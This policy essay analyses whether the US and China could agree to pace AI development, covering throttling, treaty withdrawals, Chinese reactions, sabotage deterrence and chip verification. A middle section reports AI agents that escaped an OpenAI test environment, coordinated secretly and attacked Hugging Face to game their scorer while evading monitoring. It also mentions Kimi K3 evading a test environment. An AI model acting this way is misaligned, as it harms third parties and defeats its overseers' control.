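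A ceiling that applies to both countries is easier for China to accept, because China could catch up without breaking the agreement. Gan discusses one such proposal, Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. China would have six years to reach the ceiling before the pause began. Many Americans would object to giving China that chance, and Gan warns that rules that slow development late let the follower catch up with the leader when the systems are already very capable.

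Washington could also compensate China for accepting second place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree on checks that fall mainly on the United States, because it has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China might also get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

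China's status in the agreement would also matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes the United States and China the initial members of its governing council and supports each country's own efforts to check on the other. Equal standing would address Beijing's complaint about rules written in groups that exclude China, though it would not make Chinese AI as advanced as American AI.

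### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published on October 6, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that makes it permanently inferior. They say Washington must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. They argue that the United States has a reason to want such a deal, citing calls for a slowdown by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

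The article's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing," suggests an exchange in which Washington would give up slowing China down by force and both countries would pace themselves. In the example above, throttling would move the countries from the top row to the bottom one. China would prefer an even race worth 44 to a freeze worth 30, but it would prefer the freeze to a losing race worth 22. Offers on trade would instead make the agreement itself worth more than 30.

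Washington could restrict several things that Chinese AI developers depend on. Parekh writes that they have kept close to the frontier by using Nvidia chips smuggled into China, renting others in data centers just outside the country, and distilling the outputs of American models. Washington and its allies also control the machines China needs to make its own advanced chips. In return for China's agreement, Washington could offer lower tariffs or legal access to better chips. The two governments already negotiate over AI and trade together. At the September summit, they agreed on the AI incident channel and on further work toward tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

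The proposal is tougher than what Goldstein and Salib wrote a year and a half earlier. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they argued that collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress. A month later, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they asked the two countries to back the world's best AI lab together. A joint lab would have avoided the second-place problem, since neither country would have been second.

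The threat of throttling also differs from the permanent denial that Dodge and Hochberg recommend. A threat works only if the other side believes it can avoid the punishment by agreeing. If Washington were going to cut off Chinese labs whether or not they slowed down, Beijing would gain little by slowing them.

### Objections to throttling

One objection is that Beijing may not believe the threat. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported on November 11 that President Trump had, according to its sources, approved new curbs on chip sales three times, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled them. But within days the administration had new restrictions aimed at Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). Parekh wrote that by the end of the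 month Washington and the American labs had moved against smuggling, rented chips and distillation all at once.

That makes the threat more believable but may weaken it as a bargaining tool, because nobody appears to have told China that it could end the curbs by pacing its AI. Trump's position leaves room for a bargain. On November 20 he said he wanted only older chips sold to China and would not mind selling none, while also negotiating a "very comprehensive deal," according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2, describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and calls a middle path more likely than either.

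Throttling also gives China a reason to stop needing American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the Biden administration's controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Parekh describes Huawei, whose chips replace Nvidia's, as increasingly central to Chinese AI. Each use of the threat may therefore make the next one less effective. China can also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China has become less vulnerable to American tariffs since the Phase One negotiations and has withheld critical minerals and magnets.

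The offer of chips may be worth less than it seems. Lutnick said in September that China had not taken up Trump's offer to sell it advanced AI chips, according to IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026). But Chinese companies clearly want American chips, since they go to great trouble to smuggle and rent them. Beijing may have been protecting its own chipmakers, and could respond differently to newer chips offered as part of a larger settlement.

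Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants AI safety talks kept entirely separate from trade and economic competition, so that existential risks don't become bargaining chips. That is good advice for an incident hotline, which a tariff dispute could shut down while both countries still needed it. It is harder to follow for a pacing deal, because pacing would directly affect economic competition.

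The example also suggests that the pressure needed to make China sign could convince American leaders that they no longer need an agreement. Throttling that cuts China's expected value from racing to 22 raises the American value to 66. A freeze would still be worth slightly more to the United States, but only if its leaders believed that the risk of catastrophe was 20 percent. A president who thought the risk was 5 percent would value racing at about 78 and would keep racing.

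### Would the United States stay in?

Under a pacing deal, China would lose time that it couldn't recover, so Beijing would have to judge whether Washington would comply. In four well-known cases, an American president left an agreement that a predecessor had made.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement with Moscow that limited missile defenses. He said the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. China was not a party to the treaty, but American defenses threatened its nuclear force more than Russia's. China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, while Russia had thousands of warheads.

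China did help negotiate the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that the deal's main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. The sanctions that Trump restored also hit Chinese companies that bought or shipped Iranian oil. This is probably the worst of the four precedents for an AI agreement, because Iran was complying when the United States left.

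The United States withdrew from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019 after Russia violated it. American officials also complained that the treaty barred the United States from building missiles that China was free to build. Later that month, the Pentagon tested a missile that the treaty had banned. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, said China would not "stand idly by" if the United States put such missiles in Asia.

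A bargain between Presidents Obama and Xi helped produce the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second exit in January 2025. He argued that the agreement would make Americans lose jobs and money while letting China's emissions keep growing. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was "concerned" by the second withdrawal.

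Some of these reasons were better than others, and Russia had broken the missile treaty. But a country deciding whether to join an AI agreement would still have to consider that a later president could find good reasons to leave it, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but that approval didn't keep the United States in the two missile agreements.

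None of the four cases involved secret American cheating, so Beijing has more reason to fear that Washington would withdraw openly than that it would cheat in secret. American companies have far more compute than Chinese companies and could speed up faster after a withdrawal. A long notice period would reduce the danger, as would concessions that China could keep, such as chips already delivered. But Washington would be reluctant to deliver those concessions early because it couldn't take them back.

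### Safety as containment

China's other main reason for distrust is that Americans have openly said they want to stay ahead. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls on AI chips, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The next year, at a Security Council debate on AI, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs," as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts.

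The controls also have some roots in AI safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to compute governance, the idea of controlling AI development by restricting hardware, and says that supporters of this idea gradually came to see China as the most important target. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that inspectors who counted chips for a treaty would also help Washington enforce an embargo.

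Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to Thorbecke. Mark Beall, who told Congress in 2025 that there might be room to discuss guardrails, met a similar suspicion in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. Arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse, but the remark suggests why the nuclear precedent appeals more to Americans than to the Chinese.

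Chinese scholars who favor cooperation tend to look for forms that need little trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, welcomed the American proposal for incident alerts because it only requires both sides to admit that they share some vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Lim and Kok add that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, an objection that would apply to a freeze but not to incident alerts.

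### How China received the pacing proposals

When Dario Amodei proposed pacing AI development on September 12, he combined it with measures against China. He wanted Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools from China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expected these steps to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. He also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

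Chinese state media focused on the measures against China. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). China Daily wrote that Amodei wanted "to blunt China's AI advance" (Morales, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, 2026).

The most substantial criticism came from the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang, who pointed out in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China's AI and widen the American lead. Amodei could answer that a lead gives democracies room to pace their AI development and gives China a reason to negotiate, but Beijing would still be helping with a plan designed to keep it behind. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject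 that kind of deal.

Other analysts questioned the companies' motives. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors. The analyst Zhang Xiaorong said in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the leading companies were trying to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers. The newspaper cited American critics in support, including David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the proposal regulatory capture. It also noted that Anthropic was still buying huge amounts of computing power and had not slowed its own work. That was a fair point in September, though Amodei has since announced some unilateral steps.

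Ma Jihua, another telecom analyst, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wanted the others to stop while it kept going. Americans make the same argument when they predict that China would defect, but Ma applied it to the United States.

Global Times chooses whom it quotes. Several of these people are professional commentators on telecoms or trade, and none of them speaks for the leadership. Still, they mostly attacked the American companies and the export controls, and not all of them dismissed AI's risks. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thought that companies exaggerated AI's short-term dangers but that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Around the same time, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, Castillo and Chan reported. The reaction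 shows that China dislikes pacing combined with containment, but it is little evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer of pacing that eased the controls.

### How both could stay out of a deal they wanted

Even if both governments preferred mutual restraint to racing, as in the stag hunt, each would hold back only if it thought the other was likely enough to do the same. If the rankings in the stag hunt table are treated as points, that likelihood must be at least 50 percent. If Washington and Beijing each put it at 40 percent, both would race.

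The race will then seem to confirm what each side believed, as American officials see Chinese labs speeding up and Chinese officials see American chip controls and new data centers. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. In the same article, the trade researcher Zhou Mi says Americans assume that others will treat them the way Americans would treat others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

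Waiting for the other side to go first makes an agreement harder to reach. The Center for American Progress expects that important groups may not work seriously on pacing AI development until one of the governments calls it a priority, or at least a possibility. It argues that a deal would need mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Self-interest does determine whether a deal is worth having, but each government still has to predict what the other will do after signing.

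A treaty can include a clause that delays its effect until both countries have ratified it, so that neither has to hold back alone while it waits for the other. Fear that China would stay out is therefore a poor reason for Washington not to make an offer. The clause doesn't address the fear that the other country will join and then cheat or leave.

Washington could also try to change what Beijing expects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the US government could show rivals that it would not use powerful AI to trample on them. It focuses on the government because officials could buy strategic AI from American companies or work more closely with them. If so, a promise by Anthropic or OpenAI to slow down would not reassure Beijing much unless the White House supported it.

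Just before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. That still seems a fair forecast for the near future. McGuire doubts that China would accept real limits. If China refused to freeze its AI behind America's while the chip controls stayed in place, that would not show he was right, because most countries in second place would refuse those terms. It would be much stronger evidence for his view if China refused a common ceiling with equal inspections and some relief from the controls.

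## What reasons would Beijing have to comply once it had joined?

If China had joined an agreement on terms it could accept, inspections would give it one reason to comply, because it would gain less from cheating if inspectors were likely to catch it. Supporters of agreements also argue that a secret project might harm China itself, that the Communist Party might fear AI it can't control, and that a rival might sabotage forbidden work.

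### How a secret project could endanger the cheater

The mutual vulnerability argument has four steps:

1. An AI system that escapes control, or that gives attackers powerful cyber or biological weapons, can do harm across borders.
2. China is exposed to that harm wherever the system comes from, including a Chinese lab.
3. An agreement lowers the danger by holding back the riskiest work in both countries.
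4. If China cheats, it brings part of the danger back, even if nobody finds out.

The argument works only if Beijing believes the danger is real, China cannot protect itself from it alone, and the danger arrives no later than a decisive advantage. If the advantage came first, China could take it and stop there.

Beijing's reasons to comply also depend on whose AI it fears. If it fears American AI, it has reason to sign an agreement that restrains American labs, and to avoid being caught cheating, because those labs might then start again. But it would hold back from a project it expected to keep secret only if it feared China's own AI.

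Fear of terrorism gives Beijing a good reason to keep a promise not to release models that can help design a pathogen, but a weaker reason to keep a promise not to build them. Such a model threatens China once terrorists get it, through a release, a leak or a theft, but nobody else can use it while it stays inside a military lab.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and all three published their findings on August 26.

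METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unauthorized message board, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of them joined the six-day attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents had already found a way to produce answers to their test without solving the problems, and they attacked mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer into accepting those answers. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert its researchers, and the company took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

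People disagree about how much the incident matters. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), written before the investigators reported, mentions cynics who thought OpenAI was telling a scare story to advertise its technology. Amodei acknowledges that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

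OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* points out that the models were running without the safeguards used on the company's public products, and that the model mainly responsible for the incident was a prototype OpenAI never meant to release. That is a fair defense of the products, but a secret government project would also use unreleased models, and fewer outsiders could question how its staff ran them.

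The incident shows that an AI system can harm others besides its developer without anyone intending it. The risk of such an accident would deter Beijing from cheating only if it threatened China itself, and the incident is weaker evidence that the harm comes back to the developer. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and the main victim was another American company.

### How Chinese officials and experts responded

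Much of the early Chinese commentary was about American failings. Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack with American models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). It used GLM-5.2 instead, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Xinhua wrote that the model "saved the day," though ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident* concludes that Hugging Face used it mostly to investigate after the attack.

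Global Times interviewed Chinese experts for *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, blamed the closed American approach to AI. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, said cooperation was far more necessary than confrontation and suggested that China and the United States monitor risks together. ChinaTalk reports that in July Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, called for fixed limits on agents' computing power, running time and network access.

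After the investigators reported, Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, wrote that safety research could no longer avoid the question of detecting such behavior. In a separate article, the newspaper interviewed Huang Wenhong of an institute under the industry ministry, who advised treating every agent as a possible insider threat.

On August 30, the state broadcaster's Yuyuan Tantian account published an essay setting out terms for discussing AI safety with Washington. According to the Center for American Progress, two of the terms were that the governments should first separate genuine threats from technological competition, and that the United States should prove that any rules also bind its own companies. Most of the essay attacked Anthropic, but it set conditions for talking about rules and did not reject having them.

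Two weeks later, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). ChinaTalk judges that Beijing expects such threats to reach China eventually but does not yet feel much urgency. Most of these responses treat a rogue AI as something American companies produce, or as a security problem that good engineers can solve. Leaders who see it either way would have little reason to fear a secret project of their own.

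### Does Beijing think its own AI could escape?

There is some evidence that it does. Beyond the official statements already described, Xi spoke in July of AI "loss of control," apparently for the first time in public. The analyst Rebecca Arcesati pointed this out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on his speech. In September, China issued a third version of its safety framework, which warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

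Chinese labs have also had warnings. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a British test environment. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, calls the behavior of agents "untrustworthy."

However, Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that Xi's speech shows he shares the worries of foreign safety researchers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on visits around the same conference, found that regulators still focused on political content and that most leading labs treated safety as a matter of legal compliance. According to the report, proposals about loss of control will probably get little response in China, and cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse is more promising. But the risk of misuse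 gives Beijing less reason than loss of control would to limit work it keeps secret.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested another reason for the lack of fear. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks Americans were debating, and said developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks." Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, gives a similar explanation for why China's leaders now talk more about safety. In her view, they saw the danger as distant while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that the models are approaching the frontier. If she is right, an agreement that started while China was behind would start when its leaders feared the danger least.

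### Would the danger come before the advantage?

The July attack came long before any AI system could decide a war. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. China would suffer heavily from such an event, and the agents' developer would not necessarily have gained any military advantage.

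The same course of action could also bring both the advantage and the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the most plausible route to dominance is to let AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight. They think this is also a plausible way to lose control of those successors.

But a government might gain a large military advantage without going that far, because AI doesn't have to be capable enough to deceive its makers to control a drone. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, Amodei says that Chinese projects in the lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, even if they avoided the risks.

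Bauschard answers that a better model is not enough to produce drones, since a country also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. This supports the mutual vulnerability argument, because if turning AI into military power takes longer, there is more time for something to go wrong first. But China is the world's largest manufacturer, so the delay might be shorter there.

Early accidents could also make a cheater bolder. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the July attack, and any competent secret project would do the same after a few small escapes. Its managers might then decide that they had learned how to prevent a large one.

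### Could China protect itself alone?

China filters its internet traffic and can disconnect whole regions. It cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009. From 2020 to 2022, it used closed borders and lockdowns to keep COVID-19 deaths low, at a very high economic cost. Given this experience, China's leaders might think they could keep out a foreign rogue AI, or at least recover faster than the United States.

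Such measures would help less against a system that had escaped from a lab inside China. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals depend on domestic networks, so the government could not shut those networks down for long. The COVID policy collapsed in December 2022 when a more contagious variant spread despite the lockdowns, which suggests that a pathogen designed to spread would be hard to contain.

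China might rely on better AI for defense instead. Huang, the researcher at the industry ministry's institute, says defenders must use AI to fight AI. Zhou thinks companies in critical industries need models they can run and control themselves. If they are right, fear of rogue AI could become a reason to cheat, because a government that expected an attack would want the strongest AI it could get to defend itself. An agreement could allow defensive work, but a model that finds software flaws can be used to exploit them as well as fix them.

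### Why the Party might fear AI, or want more of it

The Communist Party's main interest is staying in power. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could threaten its rule by causing chaos across the country. Leaders who don't believe that AI could cause human extinction could still worry about this if they think a powerful system might not follow their orders.

A secret project would also create a political danger inside the state. Katzke and Futerman warned that superintelligence would give a few people enough power to threaten American democracy, and a similar group in China could threaten the ruling party. Xi has removed many senior generals since 2023, so he may be reluctant to give a small group of officers and engineers control of such a system. Foreign inspectors who kept the project from starting would reduce that risk to him.

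But the Communist Party's desire for control also gives it a reason to cheat, because AI is useful for surveillance and censorship. China is the leading exporter of surveillance equipment, according to the Center for American Progress, and uses similar technology at home. This reason is weaker than it seems, because recognizing faces and censoring messages does not require frontier AI, and an agreement that limited only the most capable systems would still allow most of that work.

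Military strength is a better reason to cheat. Leaders who suspect that Washington wants to end Party rule could see a secret project as insurance against an American breakout. They may also see little risk in it. The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably trusts its own labs and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. A government with that view would gain by binding the Americans while continuing in secret, much as Dodge and Hochberg predict.

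The leadership's trust in the labs could be mistaken, because fear of disorder leads officials to hide bad news. In early 2003, officials concealed many of Beijing's SARS cases until a military doctor exposed them in April. The leadership then fired the health minister and the city's mayor. Engineers who had briefly lost control of a secret AI system would have similar reasons to keep quiet, so Xi might not learn how dangerous the project was.

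### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence that could work even on leaders who trust their own labs. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate its rivals and even defeat their nuclear forces. A rival that expected this would therefore try to stop the project. It could secretly disrupt training, launch open cyberattacks on data centers or, as a last resort, bomb them. Because each government would expect this response, each would have a reason not to seek sole control of superintelligence.

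The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a country threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This kind of sabotage would come earlier, before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja say it therefore doesn't matter much whether the victim can prove who did it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) offers three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and US cyberattacks on North Korea's. These are only partly encouraging. Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. None of the three countries could have retaliated as strongly as China could.

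One objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack would have to be before the United States answered with nuclear weapons. A year later, their line looks harder to apply. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its successors was already driving faster progress. People were still involved, but a foreign government would have trouble judging how much of the work they were doing. A treaty could set a clearer line, such as a limit on the compute used in one training run.

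Governments may also fail to see a project in time, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centers are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that most labs have weak security. That weakness may not last, because labs are trying to keep thieves out, and the same defenses keep saboteurs out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

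Even a limited strike could start a war between nuclear powers. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND worry that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but blame the race to superintelligence and say agreed steps of escalation would make it less likely. That is a fair answer to advocates of racing, but it doesn't address the case for a treaty without threats of sabotage. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could make Chinese leaders think they were running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the lead became permanent.

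Rehman and his colleagues also ask why the threat of sabotage would make anyone stop. A country that halts its program loses it, just as it would if saboteurs succeeded, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. This is a strong objection to relying on sabotage alone, but it is weaker under a treaty, because a country that complies also gets its rival's restraint and whatever else the treaty promises. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see deterrence as a path toward agreements that countries can verify and enforce. If China could likewise disrupt a secret American project, it would have less reason to cheat out of fear that the United States was cheating first.

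### A cheater that trusts its own safety methods

Governments have sometimes done dangerous work in secret even though they shared the danger. The Soviet biological program turned smallpox into a weapon, although an outbreak could have spread through Soviet cities. In 1942, a few physicists working in secret toward the American atomic bomb considered whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, which would have endangered everyone. They correctly calculated that it would not, and the United States tested a bomb three years later without consulting other countries.

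Supporters of the mutual vulnerability argument can reply that AI differs from stored smallpox because it might act to escape containment. This would affect compliance only if Beijing believed it.

The earlier example of China's choice shows how much belief matters. Complying was worth 60 to Beijing, cheating undetected was worth 100, and getting caught was worth 20. Suppose losing control of the secret project would be worth 0.

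| Chance of losing control, as Beijing sees it | Value of undetected cheating | Chance of timely detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 95 | 47% |
| 20% | 80 | 33% |
| 40% | 60 | None |

A government that puts the risk of losing control at 5 percent is almost as hard to deter as one that sees no risk. The result changes if Beijing thinks losing control would be far worse than getting caught. If it values that loss at −400, a 5 percent risk lowers the expected value of undetected cheating to 75, and a 27 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. China would still cheat if it thought it would not be detected.

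American evidence might make Beijing less confident that a secret AI project would be safe. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks that honestly showing China what Americans observe is "a huge way" to influence it. The center proposed a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, with time for Chinese questions. Sharing better ways of controlling AI could have the opposite effect, by making a secret project safer and therefore more tempting. Washington might still want to share them, because if China did cheat, they would make its secret project less dangerous to Americans.

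## Could secret AI development in China be detected?

China could break a restraint agreement in a data center that inspectors know about or in a secret one. Inspectors have to check what the chips are computing, and at a secret site they first have to find the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND Corporation working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, recommends several independent methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them at once.

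Some of these methods already work, despite Dodge and Hochberg's claim that nobody can inspect the inputs to AI.

| Method | What it detects | What it needs from China | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that go missing | Little for foreign chips, factory access for Chinese ones | Largely, but only for new chips |
| Satellites, heat and power data | Large hidden sites | Nothing for satellites, utility records for power data | Yes, above about 10 megawatts |
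| Devices that check computations | Forbidden work at declared sites | Access to the hardware | No, only pilots exist |
| On-site inspections | Undeclared chips, tampering and forbidden work | Entry, sometimes at short notice | Yes, once a treaty allows them |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Any violation that people know about | Nothing | Yes, but unreliably |

### Following chips from the factory

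AI chips are easiest to count when they leave the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three South Korean and American companies make most of the fast memory they need. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who works on treaty design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated that about three factories produce all the key processors. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip and track it to a monitored data center.

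Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think tracking chip production would work today, provided that any factory inspectors couldn't track had to stop production. China's consent matters little for chips made in Taiwan, but Huawei's chips come mostly from Chinese factories, so foreign inspectors would have to work there too. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that China could secretly build another factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because such factories are too large and complex.

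Inspectors could also check that a chip stays where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a test in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 kilometers away. If the chip doesn't reply, inspectors know that it may be missing but not where it went. The paper suggests first trying such methods to enforce export controls, which the United States could do without a treaty.

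Trade statistics can also reveal missing chips. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Isabel Juniewicz of the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Like the air measurements that exposed illegal CFC-11, the mismatch suggested a violation but didn't show where it had happened. But if the Chinese government were hiding chips, it could also falsify its import figures.

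### Finding large sites

Data centers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which they have to get rid of. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip released in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. The building could be as small as 2,000 square meters, and such equipment would look out of place on it. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

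An installation of 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hotel's or supermarket's, and one of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test, in which software that examined satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the sites in the test were not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government actively concealed its work, nobody could fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

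Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centers draw steady power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold-storage warehouses and many factories do too, and the records belong to Chinese utilities. Satellites and power data are therefore most useful for listing suspicious buildings for inspectors or spies to examine.

### A hidden data center with 100,000 chips

Suppose China hides 100,000 H100s at one site and each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. Together they would finish a training run of 10^27 operations in about 290 days. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 140 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of 100,000 American homes.

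Outside analysts estimate that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, half as many as the hidden run would use. The compute used to train leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year, so the largest runs of late 2026 have probably passed 10^27. The hidden site could therefore train a model at roughly frontier scale, but the run would take most of a year.

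The site would be small by American standards. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1,200 megawatts. xAI's first data center in Memphis, which opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, is closer in size. In 2025 an environmental group flew a plane with a thermal camera over it and counted 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. China could keep such a plane out of its airspace but couldn't stop satellites from passing overhead.

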